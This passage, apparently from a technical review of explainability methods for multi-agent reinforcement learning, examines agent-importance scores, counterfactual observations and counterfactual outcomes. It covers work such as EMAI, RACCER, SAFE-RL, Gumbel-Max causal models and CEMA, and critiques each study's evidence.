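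Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks. At every step, they randomised the action of the agent that a method rated most important. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising the action of a randomly chosen agent. A result above 1 means the agents selected by the method were more influential than those selected at random. They compared EMAI with StateMask applied to one agent at a time, with value estimates learned in training, and with a method based on the gradients of the policy.

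| Task | EMAI | StateMask | Learned values | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, nine mixed units | 4.34 | 2.45 | 2.87 | 2.66 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 1.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Football, counter-attack | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Football, three against one | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navigation, spreading out | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
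| Navigation, with communication | 3.63 | 2.86 | 2.25 | 2.21 |

EMAI had the highest result in every task, but its lead in football was small. The test also suits EMAI well, because EMAI learned which agents matter by randomising their actions, as the test does. A second experiment is better evidence because it added noise to the chosen agent's observations instead. In the battle of 27 marines, this lowered the team's reward by 1.41 when EMAI chose the agent and by at most 0.48 when another method did. The researchers also replaced the chosen agent's actions with actions from successful episodes. In the counter-attack scenario, this raised the reward by 1.44 when EMAI chose the agent and by at most 0.07 when another method did.

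None of these comparisons includes Shapley values or a leave-one-out score, so they don't show whether learning a mask is better than measuring contributions directly. In a survey of 36 people, 75% thought EMAI's explanations were closer to human intuition, and 58% found them helpful for finding flaws in a strategy.

A high EMAI score means that random actions by the agent would do harm, but the agent's actual actions may not have been useful. For example, a robot waiting beside a busy doorway can get a high score because a random move might put it in the way.

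*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) trains the masks and the agents' policies at the same time. Each agent has a mask that marks states where its action can be random, and the agents share these states so that the others can explore different ones. The method outputs a set of critical states for each agent but doesn't divide credit among the agents. Because the masks affect training, it also can't explain a team already trained without them.

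Maliha and Hougen compared MAGIC-MASK with StateMask, EDGE and two other methods on Connect 4, Pong, a card game and a driving simulation. Randomising the actions at the steps that each method marked as critical lowered the reward by 15.0% to 16.2% for MAGIC-MASK and by 10.1% to 14.9% for the others. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means better identification of critical states, but describe their result as the smallest drop, although it is the largest in their table. In a football task, the reward fell by 3.25 with MAGIC-MASK and by 2.00 with EMAI.

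These numbers are hard to interpret because both the agents and the explanations differed. The MAGIC-MASK agents already earned higher rewards, and a larger drop could mean that their policies cope less well with random actions. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to the same trained agents.

### Influence on teammates' decisions, without a reward

The scores for whole agents described so far all depend on a reward or another measured outcome. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) uses only the agents' policies. Its *Intended Cooperation Value* measures how an agent's action changes what its teammates are inclined to do next. This is closer to the supervisor's question about why the first robot waited, because it measures an effect on another agent's decision.

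In the method's introductory example, two agents have to reach a target, and a lock blocks the second agent's shortest path. The first agent steps on a key that opens the lock. This makes the second agent more certain to take the open path, and the method credits the first agent for that. Certainty here means low *entropy*, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. The method also measures whether the agents' preferences are aligned by swapping their positions and checking whether they would act alike.

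When all agents act at once, the next state doesn't show which action had which effect. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore process the actions one at a time. After each action, they feed the partly updated state to the policies of the agents that have yet to act and measure how the policies' outputs change. They average these changes over different action orders and the steps of the episode.

When agents act in parallel, the researchers reconstruct the intermediate states from recorded ones. This assumes that each action changes only the acting agent's part of the state, which they acknowledge may be true only in simple environments. The assumption fails when two robots try to enter the same cell, because the result of one robot's move depends on the other's.

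They compared these effects with changes in the agents' value functions in cooperative and competitive tasks, and report that their method identifies behaviour that benefits the team. But one agent can make another's action more certain without helping it. Suppose the doorway is empty and the second robot faces the first, which is equally likely to drive or wait. If the second robot turns away, the probability of driving rises to 0.9. If it moves into the doorway, the probability of waiting rises to 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, so a score based on certainty alone would give the second robot the same credit for blocking the doorway as for leaving it clear.

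## What would the agent have had to observe to act differently?

Suppose the second robot is standing in the doorway, facing away, and the first robot waits. The observation is (0, 1), and under the policy used earlier, $P(\text{go})=0.1+0.4\,x_1+0.4\,x_1x_2$, the probability of driving on is 0.1. If the doorway were empty, the observation would be (1, 1) and the probability would be 0.9, so (1, 1) is a counterfactual state for this decision.

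Many altered observations could make a robot drive on, so a method needs a rule for picking one. The usual rule is to take the smallest change that works, among observations that could plausibly occur:

$$\min_{o'}\; d(o,o')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(a\mid o')=a'\ \text{ and }\ o'\text{ plausible}.$$

Here $o$ is the actual observation, $o'$ is the altered one, $a'$ is the alternative action, and $d$ is a measure of distance. Methods differ mainly in how they define $d$ and which altered observations they accept as plausible.

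### The distance objective

The standard objective comes from work on single predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term measures how far the model's output $f(x')$ is from the desired output $y'$, and the second measures how far $x'$ is from the actual input $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing $y'$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

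In the doorway example, let the target probability of driving be 0.9 and let $d$ be the sum of the absolute changes. With $\lambda=1$, the best answer is a doorway that is 22% empty, which raises the probability only to 0.28. With $\lambda=10$, the doorway is 92% empty and the probability is 0.84, but neither doorway can exist.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a network that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search returned grade point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting the distance for each feature's spread brought the averages back into a normal range.

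One suggested default is to divide each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies, and add up the results. Minimizing this sum tends to change only a few features. It doesn't suit warehouse observations, though, because a flag that is 0 most of the time has a median absolute deviation of zero, so any change to it would count as infinitely large.

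A feature can matter even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Clearing the doorway is enough here only because the second robot faces away. If the second robot faced the first, clearing the doorway would raise the probability only to 0.5.

Another difficulty is that the objective is nearly the same as the one used to fool image classifiers, whose labels can flip after changes too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered input comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

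### Why a small change can be out of reach

In a sequential task, two observations can have nearly the same features and still be many steps apart, or have no route between them. In a chess example from their 2022 review, Gajcin and Dusparic used a method from supervised learning to find a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The result looked much like the original position, but no sequence of legal moves led to it.

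The same can happen at the doorway. Suppose the first robot observes the whole warehouse, with one flag per cell for "another robot is here", and drives on only if both the doorway and the cell beyond it are free. There are two candidate counterfactuals:

- Deleting the second robot changes one flag, but robots don't vanish, so this observation never occurs.
- Moving the second robot two cells onward changes two flags, one for the cell it leaves and one for the cell it enters. This takes two joint steps in which the first robot waits and the second drives. If the first is certain to wait and the second drives with probability 0.6 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

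If distance is the number of changed features, the deletion is the closer counterfactual. The deletion shows what the network responds to, but a supervisor who wants to know when the robot will move needs the second counterfactual.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore propose redefining the usual criteria for counterfactuals to suit reinforcement learning. Distance should include the number of steps between two states, and the search should not change anything the environment's rules fix, such as the location of a goal. They also suggest showing the user the actions that lead to the counterfactual. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, the answer to "why didn't you attack?" might be that the agent would first have to build an army.

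They also point out that the reason for an action may lie outside the observed situation. A self-driving taxi might take a long route to collect another passenger. The relevant counterfactual then changes the taxi's goal, and a search over observations can find it only if the goal is one of the policy's inputs.

### Generating game frames

For agents that play from images, changing pixels one by one mostly produces noise. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a set of networks to draw a complete new frame of an Atari game:

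1. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Its training penalises it if another network can work out the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, so they mostly describe what is irrelevant to the choice.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from these 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in what the encoder left out.
3. A third network maps the agent's own internal representation into a smoother space, where small movements are more likely to correspond to realistic situations.
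4. To explain a decision, the method starts at the agent's current point in this space and moves a short distance, until the agent would prefer the alternative action. It then passes the new action probabilities to the generator, along with the original 16 numbers.

The search measures distance inside the agent's network, not in pixels, and ensures only that the new internal point leads to the alternative action. The generator then draws a picture from that point, but the agent might not choose that action if it received the picture as input. Some pictures also show impossible states, such as one from the submarine game Seaquest with two player submarines.

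In a first study, 30 people rated the realism of Space Invaders frames on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated counterfactuals 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93.

A second study tested whether the explanations were useful. Sixty people watched videos of two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not observe its own ship, and had to work out which agent was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations and answered again. Half the participants saw generated frames, and the other half saw the nearest real frame, as measured by the agent's internal representation, from 25 million recorded frames in which the agent had acted differently.

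| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frame | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody named the fault before seeing the explanations, and random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, but real frames clearly didn't help. They were perfectly plausible, but often differed so much from the original that people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

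Olson and colleagues weakened the comparison by choosing the alternative action differently for the two kinds of explanation. To show each method at its best, they took the action with the largest internal change for generated frames and the one with the closest match for real frames. They also tuned the generator for the faulty agent to make its changes more visible, so the result applies to hand-tuned explanations.

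### RACCER: searching through possible play

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, avoid impossible states by searching only among states that the agent can reach from the current one. Their method needs a simulator. It looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state where the agent would choose $a'$, and it minimises a weighted sum of three costs:

$$L=\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S.$$

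- *Reachability*, $R$, is the number of actions in $A$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *Fidelity*, $F$, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all these actions. If an agent prefers blue keys, "it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" gets a high cost.
- *Stochastic uncertainty*, $S$, is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses $a'$ after the sequence. To estimate it, the method replays the sequence several times and counts how often this happens.

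The search builds a tree with the current state at its root. It repeatedly picks a promising state, tries every action there, and scores the results to decide where to look next. After 300 rounds, it discards the states where the agent would not choose $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the lowest cost.

At the doorway, waiting twice gives $R=0.1$ if the longest permitted sequence has 20 actions. $F$ is about 0 because the first robot is sure to wait, and $S$ is 0.7. With equal weights, the total is 0.8. If waiting six times gave a 90% chance of a clear path, the total would be 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.4. RACCER would then return the later state because its total is lower.

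Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a method by Huber and colleagues that learns to translate states in which the agent takes one action into similar states in which it takes another. They tested both on a small grid where the agent must get a clear shot at a dragon while trees regrow, and on Frozen Lake, where the agent can slip. All of RACCER's counterfactuals produced the desired action, compared with 58% and 46% of GANterfactual-RL's. But RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% and 81% of cases, while GANterfactual-RL always returned one. In many of the cases where RACCER found none, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

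RACCER's better scores on its own three costs are harder to interpret. When the search tree did not contain a state from GANterfactual-RL, the researchers gave that state the worst possible score of 1 on each cost. GANterfactual-RL's averages of 0.98 to 1.0 therefore mean that its states were almost never in the tree. They don't measure how hard those states were to reach.

In a user study with 121 people, those who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GANterfactual-RL. When asked which of two agents suited a given preference, such as keeping costs low, the RACCER group was right 53% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 59%, with no significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't establish how much either method helped.

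RACCER also answers a slightly different question. The supervisor asked what would have had to be different when the robot waited. RACCER's states lie in the future, so its result is "if this happens next, the robot will drive on", which psychologists call a *prefactual*.

### SAFE-RL: changing only what the agent attends to

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, returned to generated images but restricted where the generator may make changes. They first compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the agent's network. The generator receives this map, the alternative action and the last four frames, since many agents base each decision on several frames. Its training combines several goals:

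- A second network should be unable to distinguish the new frames from real ones.
- The agent should choose the alternative action when it receives them.
- Pixels outside the salient regions should stay the same.
- Translating the new frames back should recover the originals.
- The generator should correctly predict the saliency map of the new frames.

The method needs the network's weights to compute the map. The table lists how often the new frames produced the desired action, as a range across agents trained with three algorithms.

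| Task | SAFE-RL | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 99–100% | 74–78% | 81–100% |
| Roundabout | 60–100% | 28–82% | Training failed |
| Pong | 94–100% | 66–85% | 71–96% |
| Space Invaders | 46–57% | 30–35% | 71–100% |
| Ms Pacman | 39–43% | 25–41% | 76–100% |

SAFE-RL works well for driving and Pong, but in the last two games about half or more of its explanations fail to change the action. The older method has higher success rates there, which Samadi and colleagues attribute to overfitting because it kept producing the same scenes. A high success rate alone is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good.

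They also removed parts of the training objective for one highway agent. Without the saliency prediction and the penalty for changing other pixels, the method succeeded 77% of the time and altered 78% of the pixels. With both, it succeeded 100% of the time and altered 58% of the pixels, although many of those changes may be too faint to notice.

For an agent that chose to accelerate, SAFE-RL surrounded the car with other vehicles in the image so that the agent would slow down instead. Samadi and colleagues take such examples as a sign that the policy is rational. They ran no user study, but argue that findings from earlier studies of counterfactual images apply to their own images because these contain fewer irrelevant changes.

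### Later methods

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adds two faster variants of RACCER that search with an evolutionary algorithm instead of a tree. *Advance* searches future actions, as before. *Rewind* goes back several steps and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now, which is closer to the supervisor's question. The paper tests all four methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations and observes 38 features.

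| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | Advance | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed about 14 to 16 hours of training beforehand. A state counts as "plausible" if it obeys three rules about station capacity, such as a station not holding more bicycles than it has docks. States taken from the simulator should obey these rules automatically.

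A greater concern is that Advance and Rewind change about 22 of the 38 features, probably in part because demand and stock levels keep changing as the simulation runs. The resulting state can occur, but the user doesn't learn which of these changes made the agent decide differently. The deletion at the doorway is impossible, but it isolates a single cause. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people find any of these explanations useful.

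Other recent work changes the agent's actions or policy rather than its observations. *BXRL* (2026) describes a search for the smallest policy change that would reach a target, such as fewer collisions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) replaces an action, a style of behaviour or the whole policy, then simulates the counterfactual outcome.

### When other agents are part of the observation

With several agents, one has to decide which of them the counterfactual may change. The first robot might have driven on if the second had turned away, if a third had left the other route free, or if its own shelf had been lighter. An unrestricted search returns the smallest change, which depends on the encoding. If nine numbers describe each robot, moving one robot may count as a larger change than altering one number for each of two robots. A distance that counts changed agents would instead make the change to one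 robot smaller. The supervisor can also restrict the search to one robot's features, as loan explanations exclude an applicant's age.

It also matters whether the other agents would ever produce the altered state. The probability of 0.3 at the doorway comes entirely from the second robot's policy. If someone retrained that robot to clear doorways quickly, driving on with probability 0.9 at each step, the probability at the doorway would rise to 0.81, even though the first robot's network and the altered observation would not change. In SAFE-RL's highway example, the measures of realism apply to the images, not to whether the surrounding drivers would have boxed the car in.

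Partial observability makes it even harder to judge whether an altered observation is plausible. With the warehouse's default view of 3 × 3 cells, the second robot disappears from view once it drives one cell past the doorway. The observation is then the same as if someone had deleted the robot. An altered observation can therefore be impossible for a robot that observes everything but common for one that doesn't, and judging its plausibility requires the complete state.

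Finally, the agent being explained may have had no way to bring about the altered state. A loan applicant can try to earn more, but the first robot can't drive the second one out of the doorway. RACCER would give the two waits a reachability of two actions, even though they achieve nothing by themselves, and treat the second robot's moves as chance. This makes sense if the first robot can only wait. A supervisor who directs both robots could order the second one to move, so the 0.3 would be irrelevant and only the two steps would count.

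None of the methods described here deals with all three issues, since they were built and tested for one learning agent at a time. RACCER's search could be extended to joint actions, but it would grow quickly with the number of agents. With five actions per robot, two robots have 625 possible joint sequences of two steps, and five robots have almost ten million.

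## What would have happened had an agent acted differently?

Suppose the first robot waited at the doorway while the second drove through it, and the shelf arrived eleven steps later. The supervisor asks what would have happened if the first robot had kept driving. The answer is a counterfactual outcome, the result of changing that one action and letting the rest of the episode change only where the action affects it.

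Suppose the two robots choose at the same moment, and the second drives into the doorway in one of five such situations. If we run a simulator from this point many times with the first robot driving, the robots jam in 20% of the runs. With the returns used earlier, 0.904 for a clear path and 0.860 for a jam, driving gives an average return of 0.895, the same as waiting. But in the recorded episode the second robot did drive. It couldn't have reacted to a choice made at the same moment, so if the first had driven too, the robots would have jammed, for a return of 0.860, and waiting prevented that.

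### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A structural causal model makes this reasoning precise. It computes every variable from the variable's causes and a noise term. For a team of agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues use equations of the form

$$S_{t+1}=f\bigl(S_t,A_{1,t},\dots,A_{n,t},U^S_{t+1}\bigr),\qquad A_{i,t}=f_i\bigl(S_t,U^A_{i,t}\bigr).$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, $A_{i,t}$ is the action of agent $i$, and the $U$s are independent noise terms. The functions are deterministic, so the noise terms determine the whole episode. For example, the second robot's noise could be a number between 0 and 1, with the robot driving whenever the number is below 0.2.

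Computing a counterfactual outcome then takes three steps:

1. *Infer the noise.* The second robot drove, so its number was below 0.2. A record usually leaves a range of possible values, and the method draws samples from that range.
2. *Change the action.* The first robot's equation at this step becomes "drive", whatever its policy would have chosen.
3. *Replay.* The model recomputes everything that follows from the new action and the inferred noise.

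A fresh rollout skips the first step and draws new noise, so it estimates what tends to happen when the robot drives on in this state, not what would have happened on this occasion. The two differ only if there is randomness. In a fully deterministic warehouse, a single rollout gives the counterfactual outcome.

A replay keeps the other agents' noise but recomputes their moves. Once the robots jam, the second robot observes a situation that is not in the record, so its policy may well choose a different action.

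### Why data cannot settle the answer

Inferring the noise requires knowing how it enters the equations, which data do not show. Suppose actions a and b each succeed half the time, and the agent took a and failed. Would b have succeeded? Let $U$ and $U'$ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

| How the actions share noise | a succeeds if | b succeeds if | Chance that b would have succeeded |
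|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck | $U<0.5$ | $U<0.5$ | 0 |
| Separate luck | $U<0.5$ | $U'<0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Opposite luck | $U<0.5$ | $U\ge 0.5$ | 1 |

Both actions succeed half the time in every row, so all three models fit the same data. A randomised experiment couldn't tell them apart, because each trial reveals the result of only one action. Knowing the mechanism would help. If a and b are searches of two aisles for a shelf that is in one of them, the luck is opposite, and exactly one action would succeed. If both depend on whether the same lift is working, the luck is the same, and they would succeed or fail together.

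*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the recorded action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The recorded action led to state 2. One way to model the transition is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per state and pick a random point on it. If the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, where the alternative action would have led to state 3. If they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same point would have led to state 4.

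Even someone who knows every transition probability can't compute the counterfactual without a further assumption. Rerunning a simulator with the same random seed gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on how the programmers happened to turn random numbers into events.

### Gumbel-Max and noise monotonicity

Oberst and Sontag looked for an assumption that matches people's intuitions about causes. Epidemiologists already had one for cases with two outcomes, called *monotonicity*: if a treatment raises the chance of success on average, it never turns a success into a failure for any individual. Oberst and Sontag generalise this to *counterfactual stability*. If the recorded outcome was $i$, the alternative action could have led to a different outcome $j$ only if

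$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ is a probability under the recorded action and $p'$ is the probability under the alternative. In other words, $j$ must have become more likely relative to $i$. For actions a and b, both ratios are 1, so b would also have failed. In the four-state example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. The outcome would have been state 2 again or state 4, but not state 3.

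Stability rules out some outcomes but doesn't generally assign probabilities to the rest. The *Gumbel-Max* model does. It gives each possible next state $j$ a random bonus $g_j$, drawn from a bell-like curve with a long right tail called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the state with the highest total:

$$S'=\arg\max_j\bigl[\log P(S'=j\mid s,a)+g_j\bigr].$$

This method reproduces any set of transition probabilities exactly. For a replay, one samples bonuses that would have caused the recorded state to be selected, then keeps those bonuses and replaces the transition probabilities with those for the alternative action. A different state can then be selected only if its probability has risen relative to that of the recorded state.

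Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity* instead. It ranks the possible values of each variable and requires that more noise never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever the state and action. This is the interval model from before, with the ranking as the order of the intervals. For a and b, it agrees with Gumbel-Max that b would have failed. In the four-state example, the two assumptions disagree:

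| Assumption | State 2 again | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Max | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Noise monotonicity, ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, ranking 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row is the result that Oberst and Sontag wanted to exclude, because the alternative action made state 3 less likely and left the probability of state 2 unchanged. A ranking is easy to justify for quantities, such as the size of a penalty, but a patient's condition combines several vital signs and has no obvious order.

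No data can refute either assumption, and both can be wrong. They imply that searching the other aisle would also have failed, although the shelf must have been there. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest instead computing bounds on the counterfactual probability, which requires fewer assumptions. For a and b, those bounds are 0 and 1, so the supervisor would learn nothing from them.

### A false counterfactual that exposed a faulty policy

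The transition probabilities can also be wrong. Oberst and Sontag show this with simulated sepsis patients, each with four vital signs and three possible treatments. A near-optimal policy treated 1,000 patients. The researchers then deleted blood glucose and diabetes from the records, learned a model from what remained, and used it to train a new policy. The new policy was worse than the original, but two standard evaluation methods rated it higher, and the average over counterfactual replays was just as misleading.

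The individual replays were more useful. About 10% of the patients died in the record but survived in most of their replays under the new policy. In the example that Oberst and Sontag examine, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five replays ended in discharge. The learned model did not include glucose, and in its training data, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal usually led to discharge.

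A physician with access to the full chart could notice the mistake. The replays were wrong, but they pointed to the cases worth checking. This only works if the physician has information that the model lacks, and the researchers didn't test it with physicians.

### The best alternative with a few changed actions

The supervisor may not know which action to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ actions. They use the Gumbel-Max model to compute $P_\tau(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ would have led to $s'$ given the noise in the recorded episode $\tau$.

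Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best total reward obtainable from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left, and let $\bar a$ be the recorded action at that step. Then

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\begin{cases}R(s,\bar a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,\bar a)\,h(s',r-1,c)\\[4pt]\max_{a\ne\bar a}\bigl[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\bigr].\end{cases}$$

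The upper line keeps the recorded action, and the lower line uses one change to replace it with the best alternative. When no changes are left, only the upper line applies. For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and three changes, the computation takes roughly 16,500 operations, although there are over a million ways to change exactly three of the 20 actions.

The result is a rule for when to deviate rather than a fixed sequence of changes, because the best second change can depend on how the episode would have unfolded after the first. The record doesn't fully determine this, so the algorithm samples several replays and may return a different explanation for each.

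Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from a list of 11. If up to three of the themes had been changed, most patients would have improved only modestly. The total reward, which was higher for milder symptoms, would have risen by more than 3% for a fifth of the patients.

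For one patient, it would have risen by 9.5% on average. The changes were concentrated in three sessions, the earliest when the patient began to get worse after a period of recovery. The algorithm mostly replaced work on thought patterns (cognitive restructuring) with planning activities (behavioural activation). A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for patients with severe symptoms.

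The researchers take the modest gains as a sign that most therapists chose almost optimally. But there are 55 combinations of severity and theme, averaging at most about 27 sessions each, so there may be too little data to tell which themes work better. The model also assumes that severity captures everything that affects both the choice of theme and the patient's progress. If therapists used behavioural activation with patients who were likely to improve anyway, the algorithm would overestimate how much the theme helped.

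A better alternative also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The algorithm uses information about how the episode turned out, which the therapist didn't have when choosing. As the paper points out, even an optimal policy's actions can look suboptimal in retrospect.

### Separating the agents' responses from the environment's

To separate the agents' later responses from the rest of an action's effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of an episode. In the sepsis case described earlier, where the clinician could have overridden the AI system at step 10, these are:

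| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 0 |
| As recorded | What both would have chosen after an override | 0.374 |
| Override | What both would have chosen after an override | 0.82 |

The middle version could hardly occur in practice, because the clinician and the AI system respond to an override that didn't happen. Its purpose is to isolate their responses. The *total agent-specific effect* is the difference between the middle version and the record, 0.374. The *reverse state-specific effect* is the change from undoing the override while keeping the later decisions, which is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. The total effect is the agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect:

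$$0.82=0.374-(-0.446).$$

The "reverse" is necessary because the two parts may not sum to the total effect if the patient's part is measured in the more obvious way, by overriding at step 10 and keeping all later decisions as recorded. Suppose a patient recovers only if given one drug at step 10 and a second later, and the clinician would give the second only after the first. Neither drug works alone, so both parts would be zero, even though the override would have saved the patient.

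The formula solves this by assigning any effect that requires both drugs to the patient's state. It could equally assign that effect to the agents, by first changing the treatment at step 10 and then letting the later decisions change in response. This would change the shares without changing the total. So the 0.446 in the sepsis case may include some benefit that also depended on the later decisions.

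Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI system. The value of a subset of agents is the effect when only those agents respond to the override and the others repeat their recorded actions. The AI system receives the larger share. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this to assign blame. If the clinician couldn't have predicted how the AI system would respond, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it. The remaining 26.5% corresponds to the AI system's share, about 0.22 of the 0.82.

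A separate method divides the 0.446 among the patient's later states. It credits each state by how much more precise our estimate of the effect would be if we knew the noise at that step. Nearly all the credit goes to step 13. This shows where the uncertainty in the estimate comes from, but not necessarily where the treatment had its effect. If nothing were random, the method couldn't divide the effect.

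To test the agents' scores, the researchers simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI system often did not add up to their joint effect, differing by up to 95%, whereas Shapley values always add up. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI system more, the clinician's average share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode it. This result is reassuring, though any reasonable score should give zero to someone who never acts.

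The results could also depend on the ranking of states that noise monotonicity requires. Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other random rankings and got similar average shares. These shares are averaged over thousands of actions, so a single patient's scores could still change considerably.

### An agent that only gives instructions

The other experiment has three agents. Two actors trained with reinforcement learning carry coloured objects across a grid, and a language model, the planner, sends them instructions on what to pick up and where to deliver it. Some cells impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the matching colour.

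In the recorded run, both actors pick up and deliver pink objects, for a total reward of 183.2. The researchers force the second actor to pick up a green object instead. The planner then sends that actor to the green delivery point, and the first actor carries on as before. In a sample replay, the green object earns 30 less on delivery, but the second actor's penalties fall from 100 to 55 and it arrives sooner, so the total rises to 199.0.

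The second actor receives all of the agents' part of the effect. The first actor gets zero because it doesn't react. The planner changed its instruction but also gets zero, because the calculation sets the second actor's later moves directly to what they would have been, so the instruction adds nothing. Yet if the planner had repeated its original instruction, the second actor would presumably have carried the green object to the wrong place. An agent that influences the world only through others will always get zero from this method, even if they do exactly what it tells them.

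Changing the planner's original instruction from pink to green has the same total effect as changing the pick-up, but all of it is now attributed to the second actor's response and none to the environment, because an instruction can't move anything by itself. The decomposition therefore depends on which step in the chain of command the supervisor changes.

### CEMA: explaining a decision by simulating alternatives

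Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid structural causal models altogether. They argue that such a model would have to include too many factors to stay manageable when many agents interact. Their method, CEMA, requires only a simulator that can continue an episode with realistic randomness. To explain why a self-driving car changed lanes, it works as follows:

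1. Roll the episode back to a point before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 continuations, in some of which the car changes lanes.
3. Compare the car's average rewards, such as travel time and collisions, between the runs with and without a lane change. The largest difference becomes the stated purpose.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. The features with the largest weights become the stated causes.

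In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down. CEMA explains that the car will change lanes because this will decrease the time to the goal. When asked why, it explains that the other vehicle will be slower, and its answers to follow-up questions show that the other vehicle is about to turn right.

These are new rollouts, so CEMA explains what makes a lane change likely in similar situations but doesn't recover the chance events of the recorded episode. This matters less when explaining the car's reasons than when explaining the outcome, because the car chose without information about how those events would turn out.

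A bigger concern is that CEMA compares runs in which the car chose to change lanes with runs in which it chose not to, so a difference in return may come partly from the situations in which the car made each choice. Suppose the doorway robot drives when the way is clear, for a return of 0.904, and waits when the way is blocked, for a return of 0.895. Driving then appears to be worth 0.009 more than waiting, even though driving in the blocked runs would have caused a jam and returned 0.860.

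The regression has a similar weakness. Some of its features describe what other vehicles did during and after the lane change, when those vehicles may have been reacting to it. If a driver braked because the car pulled in front, the braking could then appear as a cause of the lane change.

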